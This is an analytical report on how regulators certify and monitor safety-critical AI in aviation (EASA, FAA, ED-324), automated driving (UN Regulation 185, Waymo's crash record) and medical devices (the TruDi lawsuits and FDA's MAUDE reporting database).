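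The agency also wants applicants to show that the pilot's role is realistic. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little. TCAS II often produces false alerts, and a successor that did the same could teach pilots to hesitate. Applicants therefore have to address alert design, training, and how the crew recovers from the system's errors.

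If doubts remain about the network, the aircraft needs other protection. A monitor could check whether the inputs are within the operational design domain and switch to a simpler system if they are not. Companies would also have to track performance in service. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed rules require measurable indicators and records of deviations, and they prohibit safety-related systems from learning during operation. A company would instead retrain the model on the ground and release the new version through a controlled change.

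### How the AI Act reaches aviation

Article 108 of the AI Act applies the Section B arrangement to aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Commission only has to take into account the Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, which do not include the duties to monitor systems after sale and report incidents. The omission matters less than it might, because aviation law already requires companies and crews to report safety occurrences.

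EASA is preparing the rules in two stages. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the project, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that EASA intends to amend, in areas including aircraft design, pilot licensing, drones and ground handling. The first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. It sets general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, but does not yet attach them to particular aviation rules. EASA says these requirements should also make it possible to extend the framework to areas of aviation that Article 108 does not cover.

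Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA had still not published its responses in September. The second proposal, planned for 2026, had not been published either. It will connect the general requirements to the rules for each area. Until those rules are in force, an applicant has to agree special conditions with EASA for its own project.

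EASA is extending the guidance beyond the proposal. In June 2026 it published a draft of the concept paper's third issue and invited comments until 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (which uses explicit rules and knowledge). The person responsible for a Level 3 system might be in another place or absent altogether.

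### The joint standard

Companies also need a detailed standard that both agencies accept, as they accept DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, and its American partner SAE International has been working on one since 2019. EUROCAE calls it ED-324 and SAE calls it ARP6983. Like EASA's guidance, it describes a W-shaped process, and it treats a model and the software that prepares its inputs and outputs as a single "machine learning constituent".

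The target date has slipped several times. In August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026, according to slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a later target of the third quarter, after a consultation that drew extensive comments. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with worked use cases and other supporting material to follow in June 2027.

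The first edition of the standard will cover only assurance levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A or B. A company with a collision-avoidance network would therefore still lack an agreed standard after publication. EASA's first proposal refers to the draft, so further delay could also leave companies with European rules but no agreed way to meet them.

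### The FAA starts with applications

The FAA has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency favours existing procedures and low-risk functions, and limits the first approvals to locked models, which it calls "learned" rather than "learning". When a project raises a new question, the applicant and the agency use a document called an issue paper to settle what evidence will count.

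Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. The network replaces a slower algorithm, and the pilot decides whether to follow its advice, so a level D classification was enough. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, the source of its training data, how it was trained and how well it performed in tests. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how this kind of evidence could show compliance. The case shows that the FAA and an applicant can agree on the evidence, at least for a function whose worst failures are minor. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, go further and present it as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning.

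The FAA has also told industry what it wants to know about a finished model:

- How closely its outputs match the expected ones.
- What it does inside and outside its operating conditions.
- How large an error to expect in use, and how confident the maker is in that figure.
- How much the output changes when the input changes slightly.
- Whether the data cover every valid input.

### Nothing known to be flying yet

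An agreed issue paper is not an approval to install equipment. As far as public sources show, neither agency has yet approved a neural network for a safety function in a certified aircraft. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw wrote in *ML meets aerospace* (2024) that commercial aircraft had no AI components, even in their entertainment systems.

EASA had expected to move faster. In October 2024, its AI programme manager said the framework would allow a Level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several companies had applied and that the first formal approvals should come by the end of that year. In its September 2026 paper, EASA listed guidance, a rule proposal and research among its recent work, but no approved product. It said the industry was exploring AI assistance for aircrew.

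More autonomous systems may be much further away. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and none at Level 3B until 2050. EASA's own comments in the same article give no dates.

### Too heavy or too weak?

The complaint that the method is too burdensome is most convincing for low-risk functions, such as recommending a cruising altitude. A bad recommendation wastes fuel, but the pilot can reject it, and the maker can test the network directly against the algorithm it replaces. The maker must still document the data, the training and the conversion, and it cannot claim a lower assurance level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. EUROCAE's annual report says that start-ups and smaller companies often find even the existing software standards dense and hard to apply. A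 EUROCAE group is drafting a simpler standard for lower-risk aviation software, including AI.

Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA demand different evidence, the duplicated work could make machine learning uneconomic for aircraft. Their employers would benefit from a common process, but the concern is reasonable because aircraft are sold worldwide. In June 2026 the two regulators agreed to hold regular leadership reviews of certification routes and cockpit automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).

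EASA responds to criticism that its approach is too burdensome by saying that the effort should match the risk. In its September paper, it applies this principle to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work, and says a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output.

Luettig and colleagues found support for both complaints when they applied EASA's method to a small system of their own, which uses current and voltage to identify the lamp connected to an aircraft's electronics. They met the key objectives, but many others did not apply because EASA wrote them for systems that work with people. They also criticised the guidance for setting goals without enough detail on how to reach them. EASA has tried to provide that detail through MLEAP, a two-year research project on practical ways to demonstrate learning assurance.

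The researchers then assessed the same lamp system using the Overarching Properties, a framework developed with NASA and the FAA. This meant checking whether the intended behaviour was right, whether the system carried it out correctly, and whether anything else in the system could cause harm. The assessment revealed several weaknesses in the machine learning, which suggests that a company can follow a careful process without showing that the result is safe.

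The FAA has a similar concern about ED-324, which it thinks focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. This is fair, because a company with perfect training records could still produce a network that mistakes a road for a runway. The 3/p rule still limits what measuring the finished network can show. Good measurements could provide most of the evidence needed to certify a level D altitude adviser and perhaps some level C systems, but no practical amount of measurement would be enough at level A.

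The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical use, and that humans must remain the only decision-makers. Taken literally, its position would exclude most deep networks, even one whose outputs engineers had checked at every point in a table. The association has a stronger case for holding AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system.

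For levels A and B, the most promising approach is to make the aircraft safe even when the network is wrong. A Safety Net can do this for collision avoidance because engineers have a table of the right answers. No such table exists for runway images, so a landing system would need an independent check, perhaps from satellite navigation or a radio altimeter. Much of the safety case would then depend on those older instruments.

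## Driverless cars: the UN approval rules and the US road record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than half a million driverless taxi rides a week in American cities, while no neural network is yet known to perform a safety function in a certified aircraft. Part of the reason for this difference is that, under US law, carmakers certify their own vehicles.

Europe and Japan approve vehicle types in advance, but until 2026 they had no shared rules for driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 WP.29, the UN forum in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two sets of such rules. Both cover automated driving systems, which, while switched on, steer, brake, signal and do everything else a driver does.

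### One set of requirements, two treaties

UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes countries where makers certify themselves, such as the United States. The two regulations have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt. A maker can get an approval directly under Regulation 185, but the global regulation has no legal effect until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each member is expected to start that process, and a country that cannot adopt the text tells WP.29 why.

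Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheelers. It distinguishes between systems that can ask a person in the vehicle to take over and systems that never rely on one. If nobody takes over, or nobody is there, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", usually a controlled stop.

Every system must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The other performance requirements are also broad. For example, the car must not cause collisions and must obey traffic rules.

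### What the maker has to produce

The maker first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility, controlling changes and learning from incidents. The system must cover the cars from development until the last one leaves the road. As in aviation, a sound process does not prove that the product is safe. The draft calls for periodic internal and external audits, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

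The maker has to produce a safety case, which is a structured set of claims about the system, the evidence for each claim, and arguments connecting the two. It also has to define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the car may drive itself, including the area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and traffic.

Evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, because each has weaknesses that the others can partly cover. A simulator can run a million dangerous situations but may model conditions such as rain inaccurately. Track tests use a real car, but the situations are staged. Public roads are fully realistic, but the most important situations rarely occur there. The maker therefore has to show that its simulation is accurate enough for the way it uses the results, and state where the simulation stops matching reality. These credibility rules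 are unusually detailed, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objects that they extend to the qualifications of individual staff.

Each car also carries a tamper-protected recorder for safety-related driving data. Investigators must be able to read it through a connection that follows a published standard, and the car's display must show when the system was switched on and off. After a crash, the record can show whether a person or the software was driving.

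### Working through one claim

Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless car to travel on motorways at up to 29 metres per second (about 65 miles per hour). One claim in its safety case might be that the car does not enter lanes that road crews have closed. The figures below are invented, but an assessor would follow the same steps.

The company splits the claim into smaller ones that it can test:

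| Smaller claim | Evidence | A doubt the assessor might raise |
|---|---|---|
| The car detects the closure in time to stop | Track tests by day, at night and in rain | Real crews may place cones differently |
| It finds a lawful way past, or stops | 100,000 simulated closures | The simulation may not match the track |
| It follows police officers and road workers | Track tests with actors | Hand signals vary, and some are ambiguous |
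| If it cannot continue, it stops safely | Tests with deliberate faults | A stationary car on a motorway is itself a hazard |

The first row must specify a detection distance. If the software takes half a second to react, the car travels 14.5 metres before it starts braking. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it needs another 140 metres to stop. It must therefore detect the closure from at least 155 metres away, and the company sets the requirement at 200 metres to leave a margin.

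On the track in heavy rain, the car first detects the cones at 170 metres, but the simulator predicted 230. The car can still stop in time, but the simulator overestimates how far away the car can detect objects in rain, so the company cannot rely on the simulator's wet-weather results until it has corrected the model. The company could also exclude heavy rain from the operational design domain, but then it needs another claim, backed by evidence, that the car detects heavy rain and responds safely.

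The cars are then tested on public roads, where they have met 300 real closures without entering any. By the 3/p rule from aviation, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 closures a month might enter ten of them. The company could add a second safeguard, such as a live feed of closures from the highway authority. If the feed misses one closure in 20, and its misses are independent of the car's, the combined rate falls to one in 2,000, or about one entry every two months. The independence assumption fails when police close a road minutes after a crash, because no feed will list the closure and it may also look unlike anything in the training data.

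An assessor then has to decide whether the company has tested enough kinds of closure. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, summarises draft guidance proposed by the European Commission. The guidance suggests judging coverage by the driving environment, the skills the car needs, the type of scenario and the rules of the road, and says that none of these is enough alone. The assessor can also run confirmatory tests, some of them in simulation, inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. Tests outside the domain show what the car does when it meets a closure on a road it was never supposed to use.

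Nothing in the rules tells the assessor whether one entry in 2,000 closures is acceptable. The company proposes a figure and defends it.

### Reporting after approval

Once the cars are in use, the maker has to monitor them and report on three timescales, according to Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation. It must give prompt notice of critical occurrences, report critical and significant events within a short period, and cover broader trends in periodic reports. The maker is also supposed to use what it learns to update the safety case.

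Carmakers dislike the reporting thresholds. One depends on whether anyone needed medical attention, which the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains could cover someone who buys a bandage at a pharmacy. Another depends on whether a vehicle had to be towed, and a gentle bump that breaks a sensor can leave a driverless car unable to move. Both complaints are fair, but these two thresholds can also miss serious problems. A car that drives into an empty construction zone injures nobody and needs no tow truck, yet the same mistake on another night could kill a road worker. The periodic trend reports will have to cover such cases.

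A faulty software update can also affect every car in a fleet at once, whereas a distracted driver endangers only the people nearby. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### The start date, and the route into national approvals

The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object to Regulation 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation is adopted and enters into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, so no maker could hold an approval under it in early December 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected the rules to enter into force in roughly a month, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)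 repeated this, but that timing is wrong for Regulation 185.

The official guidance will probably arrive later still. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first authorities to receive an application may have only a draft to work from.

UN regulations enter the EU type-approval system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU rules (European Commission, 2025). The EU already has its own rules for driverless vehicles in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), and a later amendment on EUR-Lex adds technical specifications for automated parking. Regulation 185 could therefore offer a second way to get approval before it becomes compulsory, if it ever does. The AI Act adds almost no requirements directly, because cars are in Section B of its Annex I.

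Japan helped lead the drafting and belongs to the 1958 treaty. Once the regulation applies there, the transport ministry can grant approvals and will accept those from other members, as it does for brakes or lamps. An approval covers only the vehicle, so a company that wants to run a driverless service in Japan also needs a permit under traffic law. Britain also separates these steps. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to shape the technical assessment, with separate authorisation and operator licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

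Mutual recognition makes the first assessor very important. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence also bind countries that accept an approval, and Britain's representative answered that they bind only the authority granting it. This is reasonable, since repeating every assessment would defeat the purpose of the treaty. But it means that a car can reach dozens of countries on the judgement of one authority, and few officials have ever examined a safety case for a driverless car.

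China has used the global regulation as a base and added more detailed provisions. Its mandatory standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### In the United States, the checks come afterwards

American representatives helped to write the global regulation and praised the result, but Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into law. One obstacle is that federal safety standards have to be objective and measurable, so that a maker can test its own car and know whether it complies. The regulation's test, "at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver", is neither objective nor measurable. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and construction zones, and comments stay open until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

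A company does not need federal permission to operate a car without a driver, but it may need permission to remove the steering wheel. Many federal standards were written for cars with someone sitting behind one, and a manufacturer whose car cannot meet a standard needs an exemption. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 standards fit unconventional designs. Waymo has largely avoided the need for exemptions by installing its system in cars that keep the ordinary controls.

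NHTSA learns about safety problems mainly from crash reports. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and advanced driver assistance, and the 2025 version gives them five days to report the more serious ones. Consumer Reports points out that crash counts mean little without the miles driven, which the reports do not include. Twenty crashes would be alarming for a company with ten cars but excellent for one with ten thousand. Consumer Reports also wants the reports to state whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether a remote operator was helping.

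If the reports or the news suggest a defect, NHTSA can open an investigation and press for a recall. In October 2025 it began investigating Waymo after one of its cars drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. By December the company had recalled its software. Waymo owns the fleet and could update the cars remotely, which is much faster than replacing a faulty airbag. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that cars were still passing its buses after the update. A recall obliges the company to fix the defect but doesn't include a test of the repaired software before it goes back on the road.

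States decide who may operate driverless cars. In California a company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles and, to carry paying passengers, another from the Public Utilities Commission. In October 2023 the department suspended the permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. A human driver had knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is meant to reduce risk, but here it made her injuries worse. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which is a problem for any regulator that relies on the company's own account.

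### A closed freeway in California

Waymo could have used the construction-zone claim. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. The company says nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. A week later, its cars were still operating on city streets.

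A human driver can follow detour signs around a road closure, but a driverless car approved only for certain roads may have no permitted route. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), written to justify new state rules, notes that an alternative to a freeway route may lie outside the car's operational design domain, so the car might have to make a safe stop instead.

The state acted quickly and confined the ban to the roads where the problem occurred, and both are strengths of the American system. Its weakness is that the fault was discovered only once the cars were driving among the public. Under Regulation 185, Waymo would have had to explain beforehand why its cars would stay out of closures and obey police, and an assessor could have staged a closure to check. This might have exposed the fault, but I would not count on it, because a company can test 300 layouts and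 meet a different one the week after approval. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that one of two recalls the company had issued by the end of that month had no fix yet. Until there is a fix, the only protection is to limit where or how the cars drive.

### How Waymo arrives at 82%

Waymo's strongest argument is its safety record. Fortune reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

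The result depends on what counts as "comparable". A Waymo team led by John Scanlon set out the method in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis Using Police-Reported Crash Data* (2024). They count the passenger cars in police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, leave out roads it does not use, and divide by the miles people drive there. Later versions also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than one in a quiet suburb.

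The least certain step is a correction for crashes that never reach the police. Waymo has to report even minor crashes, but human drivers with minor injuries may exchange phone numbers without calling the police. Government researchers estimate that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes. Suppose the records show 2.5 cars in injury crashes per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 raises the human rate to 3.7. A fleet with 82% fewer crashes would then have a rate of 0.66, which is still 74% below the uncorrected 2.5. So even if the 2026 figure uses this correction, Waymo's lower crash rate does not depend on it.

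Insurance claims allow a comparison that does not depend on police records. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Liability claims also take some account of fault, while the crash comparison includes crashes in which someone else ran into a Waymo. Waymo staff helped to write this study too. Outsiders can check the crashes against the reports NHTSA publishes, but they rely largely on Waymo for the mileage.

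Another limit is that the human average includes drunk drivers, people on their phones and old cars with poor brakes. That average is the right comparison for city officials who want to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries. It is too easy a test for the UN standard, which requires the car to match a competent and careful driver, who crashes less than average. Engineers sometimes compare the car with a computer model of an alert person who brakes hard as soon as a danger appears. Even this may be too easy, because good drivers slow down earlier.

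The figure also provides little evidence about freeways. Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025, so they can account for only a small part of the 270 million miles.

Still, the reduction is so large that Waymo's cars are very probably involved in far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the human drivers around them.

### Deaths are another matter

About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. At that rate, 270 million miles would bring about three deaths, which is too few to compare anything with much confidence. The 3/p rule gives the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to support each of these claims:

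| Claim | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Safer than the US average | below 1.2 | 250 million |
| At least twice as safe | below 0.6 | 500 million |
| 82% fewer deaths | below 0.22 | 1.4 billion |

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation with the slightly lower death rate of the time and got 275 million miles for the first claim. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before launch by test driving alone. Waymo's cars have now driven about that far, mostly with the public on board.

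But its record includes a death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit vehicles waiting in a San Francisco street, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Although nobody would blame the Waymo, the method counts every crash a vehicle is involved in, whether a person or software is driving. With one death counted, supporting the first claim requires about 395 million miles. If researchers left out crashes like this one, they would also have to remove blameless drivers from the human figures.

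The 1.2 figure is also a rough benchmark. City streets are slower than the rural roads where many people die, so the fair figure for Waymo may be lower and the distance needed longer. But one death can involve several cars, so the average car is in a fatal crash more often than 1.2 times per 100 million miles, which shortens the distance. Strictly, the oldest miles are evidence about software that Waymo no longer uses.

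Cars with so few injury crashes are unlikely to kill more people than human drivers do, because most things that make a crash less likely, such as never speeding or looking away, also make it less deadly. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher from Carnegie Mellon University, has long warned against treating that inference as a measurement. Software can fail in rare ways that people do not, as Cruise's did, and a few such failures could outweigh many avoided minor crashes. If Waymo's half a million weekly rides averaged six miles, the company would need roughly another seven years to reach 1.4 billion miles.

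### Few pass marks

Nobody can measure a driverless car's death rate before launch, so approval has to be based on other evidence. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the work on the UN rules, told WP.29 that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

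Groups with very different interests object to the result. Consumer Reports calls the comparison with a human driver insufficient without objective criteria, and fears that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" without independent review. The motor vehicle administrators' association AAMVA (2026), whose members include the state agencies that license drivers, wants third-party review and public summaries. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports the global regulation but complains that companies have no benchmark for when they have tested enough. It also considers the ban on causing collisions impossible to meet if taken literally.

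A July 2026 draft of the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a "general concept". Under the draft, manufacturers should explain how they apply the concept, and no approach is presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore judge their cars against different imaginary drivers, satisfy authorities in two countries, and sell cars of noticeably different safety in all the others. Britain has also found requirements in the text that have no matching provision for assessing them.

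I still think the drafters were right not to rely on a fixed test. If the rules listed 50 construction closures, companies would train their systems on those 50, and a perfect score would be little evidence that a car could handle a different one. Any single accuracy threshold would also be arbitrary at this stage, because a slow campus shuttle and a motorway lorry need different thresholds.

That argument against a universal pass mark does not justify leaving out numbers. FDA's special controls for retinal software set no minimum accuracy either, but they require makers to report their results. WP.29 could similarly require each company to state in advance how often it expects its cars to enter a road closure, run a red light or brake too late, and then to publish how often they did. An authority could then compare companies, and any company that missed its own figure would have to explain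 why.

Near misses could provide some of these numbers long before deaths do. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research based on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.83. It is unclear whether the same measures work for software, because a computer can safely follow at a distance that would be reckless for a person.

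A safety case is harder to make for newer designs. In the construction-zone argument, detecting the cones, planning a path and stopping were separate steps, each with its own evidence. An end-to-end system uses one AI model for the whole task, from camera images to driving decisions, so there may be no separate detection step to test. Japan has asked WP.29's experts to consider such systems, saying that their decision-making is opaque, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and investigators would struggle to find the cause of a crash. The group that will take this up first meets on 7 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029.

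## What injury reports and recalls show about medical AI

After a crash, investigators can read the recorder in a car approved under the new UN rules. When an AI device may have hurt a patient, the public usually gets much less information, often only a short report that something went wrong while the device was in use. The best-known example is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head.

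Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to TruDi. By then the system had been on sale for about three years, and FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. By November 2025 FDA had received at least 100 more reports, which described injuries to at least 10 people, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Most of the injuries allegedly happened after the system showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one case cerebrospinal fluid leaked from the patient's nose, and in another the surgeon punctured the base of the skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

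### Two lawsuits and a recall

Both stroke patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, sued. The same surgeon, Marc Dean, operated on Ralph in June 2022 and Fernihough in May 2023. Dean had consulted for Acclarent since 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees. Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" Dean. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent wanted AI as a marketing tool, ignored Dean's warning about unresolved problems, and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. A court order keeps the supporting documents secret, and Reuters could not verify the claims.

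Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed TruDi. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says that there is "no credible evidence" linking the system or its AI to any injury and that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use at the time. Both cases were still open in February 2026.

Ralph did not know at first whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or the device, so before suing she asked a Texas court to make Acclarent testify. The appeal judge, Walker (2024), rejected the request in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* because she had not shown why she needed the testimony before filing a claim. Her lawyer had told the trial court that the nerve monitoring seemed to have worked and that, according to Dean's records, Dean did not know he was near the carotid artery. If both statements are true, a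 navigation error is more plausible, but they do not show which part of the navigation failed.

TruDi has had at least one confirmed software fault. In September 2023 Acclarent told hospitals to stop using a scraping instrument, the TruDi Curette, with version 2.3.1 of the software, because the screen showed its tip in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) attributes the fault to a software design change and lists cerebrospinal fluid leaks and skull base damage among the possible consequences. Some of the injury reports describe these same injuries. But FDA did not mention AI, and both lawsuits concern operations in which the surgeon widened the sinus opening with a balloon.

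Acclarent said TruDi's AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon picks. TruDi already showed the position of instruments before Acclarent added the AI, so a wrong position could come from the tracking hardware, a poor match between the scan and the patient's head, ordinary code, or the AI.

Reports still rose sharply, from eight in about three years to 100 in four, a roughly ninefold increase in the yearly rate. However, like crash counts for driverless cars, report counts mean little without a measure of use, and no public figure shows how many operations surgeons performed with TruDi in either period. Publicity about a recall or lawsuit can also prompt more reports, and FDA sometimes receives several about one incident.

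An increase this large is worth investigating. An investigator could replay the recorded data from an operation through the software with and without the AI features and compare the displayed positions, if the hospital had kept the data. FDA now has fewer people for this kind of work. Its main unit for testing AI models had about 40 scientists in early 2025 and then lost about 15 of them in government cuts, current and former staff told Reuters. The health department says FDA still applies the same rigorous standards and is recruiting.

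### Who reports to MAUDE

FDA collects these reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that manufacturers, importers, and hospitals and other facilities that use devices have reporting duties. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries in which their device may have played a part. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if the public needs urgent protection. Doctors can report voluntarily.

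The report records whether the event was a death, an injury or a malfunction. It also has fields for the date, the place, the reporter's occupation, whether the reporter is a health professional, and a free-text account of what happened. Standard codes sort device problems into 27 broad categories, such as electrical faults, labelling and computer software. The software category includes both ordinary programs and AI, so a researcher cannot tell from the code alone which failed.

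Makers can also report some malfunctions in grouped summaries, so the number of reports can be lower than the number of malfunctions. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) classed 552 of 903 AI devices as eligible for summary reporting.

The event type can mislead too. In 2019 a hospital patient's HeartFlow analysis, which looks for narrowed heart arteries, came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow reported an injury, then traced the error to one of its human analysts. A researcher who counted injuries without reading the account would have blamed the software.

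### Why a wrong prediction is seldom a malfunction

For reporting purposes, a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, so a wrong prediction is not necessarily a malfunction. The retinal screener IDx-DR missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease in its trial, and FDA authorised it knowing this. When a clinic finds that the software missed a patient, the software may still have performed as its maker said it would.

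Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, that doesn't show that the device failed, because it also implied a 20% chance of that outcome. The fault would show only across a group of patients, for example if the device gave the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them had the disease. People report to MAUDE one event at a time, so a single report can't show this kind of error.

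A loss of accuracy is therefore easy to miss. Suppose 500 clinics use a retinal screener, each sees 20 people with the disease a year, and a new camera reduces the software's sensitivity from 87% to 77%. The software would then miss an average of 4.6 patients a year at each clinic, up from 2.6. Staff would probably attribute the increase to chance, if they ever learned of the missed patients. Yet across the 500 clinics, the software would miss 1,000 more people a year.

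According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted implantable heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, though none of the reports mentioned an injury. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to the way data were displayed or to "user confusion". Medtronic also warns in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormalities. The company may well be right about all 16, but it did not fully explain each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusions.

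Software that is merely useless may produce no reports. A doctor who finds a triage tool unhelpful will usually ignore it, and neither the doctor nor the maker has to tell the FDA.

### Two products, most of the reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports in MAUDE. Of these reports, 857 concerned malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose meter, and neither report gave any reason to blame the meter.

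That meter, from DarioHealth, accounted for 275 reports. Another 319 concerned a bioMérieux machine that identifies bacteria and other microbes by comparing test results with a library of known profiles. Together, the two products accounted for 63% of the reports. The researchers also write that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98%, but this cannot be right, because in their own breakdown the four most-reported device types make up only 82%.

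Because the reports are concentrated in a few products, the total is a poor guide to medical AI. Many of the bioMérieux errors seem to come from gaps in the library, and some Dario users had made mistakes such as using expired test strips. A product with many reports isn't necessarily worse than its rivals, since its maker may report more diligently. Serious failures can also occur in products with few reports. A platform that forwards patients' heart-monitor alarms to staff had only two, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the right people.

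Many reports also lack basic information:

| Missing field | AI devices | Medical devices overall |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The 73% is probably too high, because the researchers' own counts (610 of 943 reports) give 65%, which is still well above the overall figure. Part of the gap may come from the Dario meter, which the company sells directly to consumers. The missing location is the most serious problem for AI, because errors that cluster in one hospital could point to an unusual scanner or a different patient population. But this field is nearly always empty for other devices too, so the weakness is in MAUDE generally.

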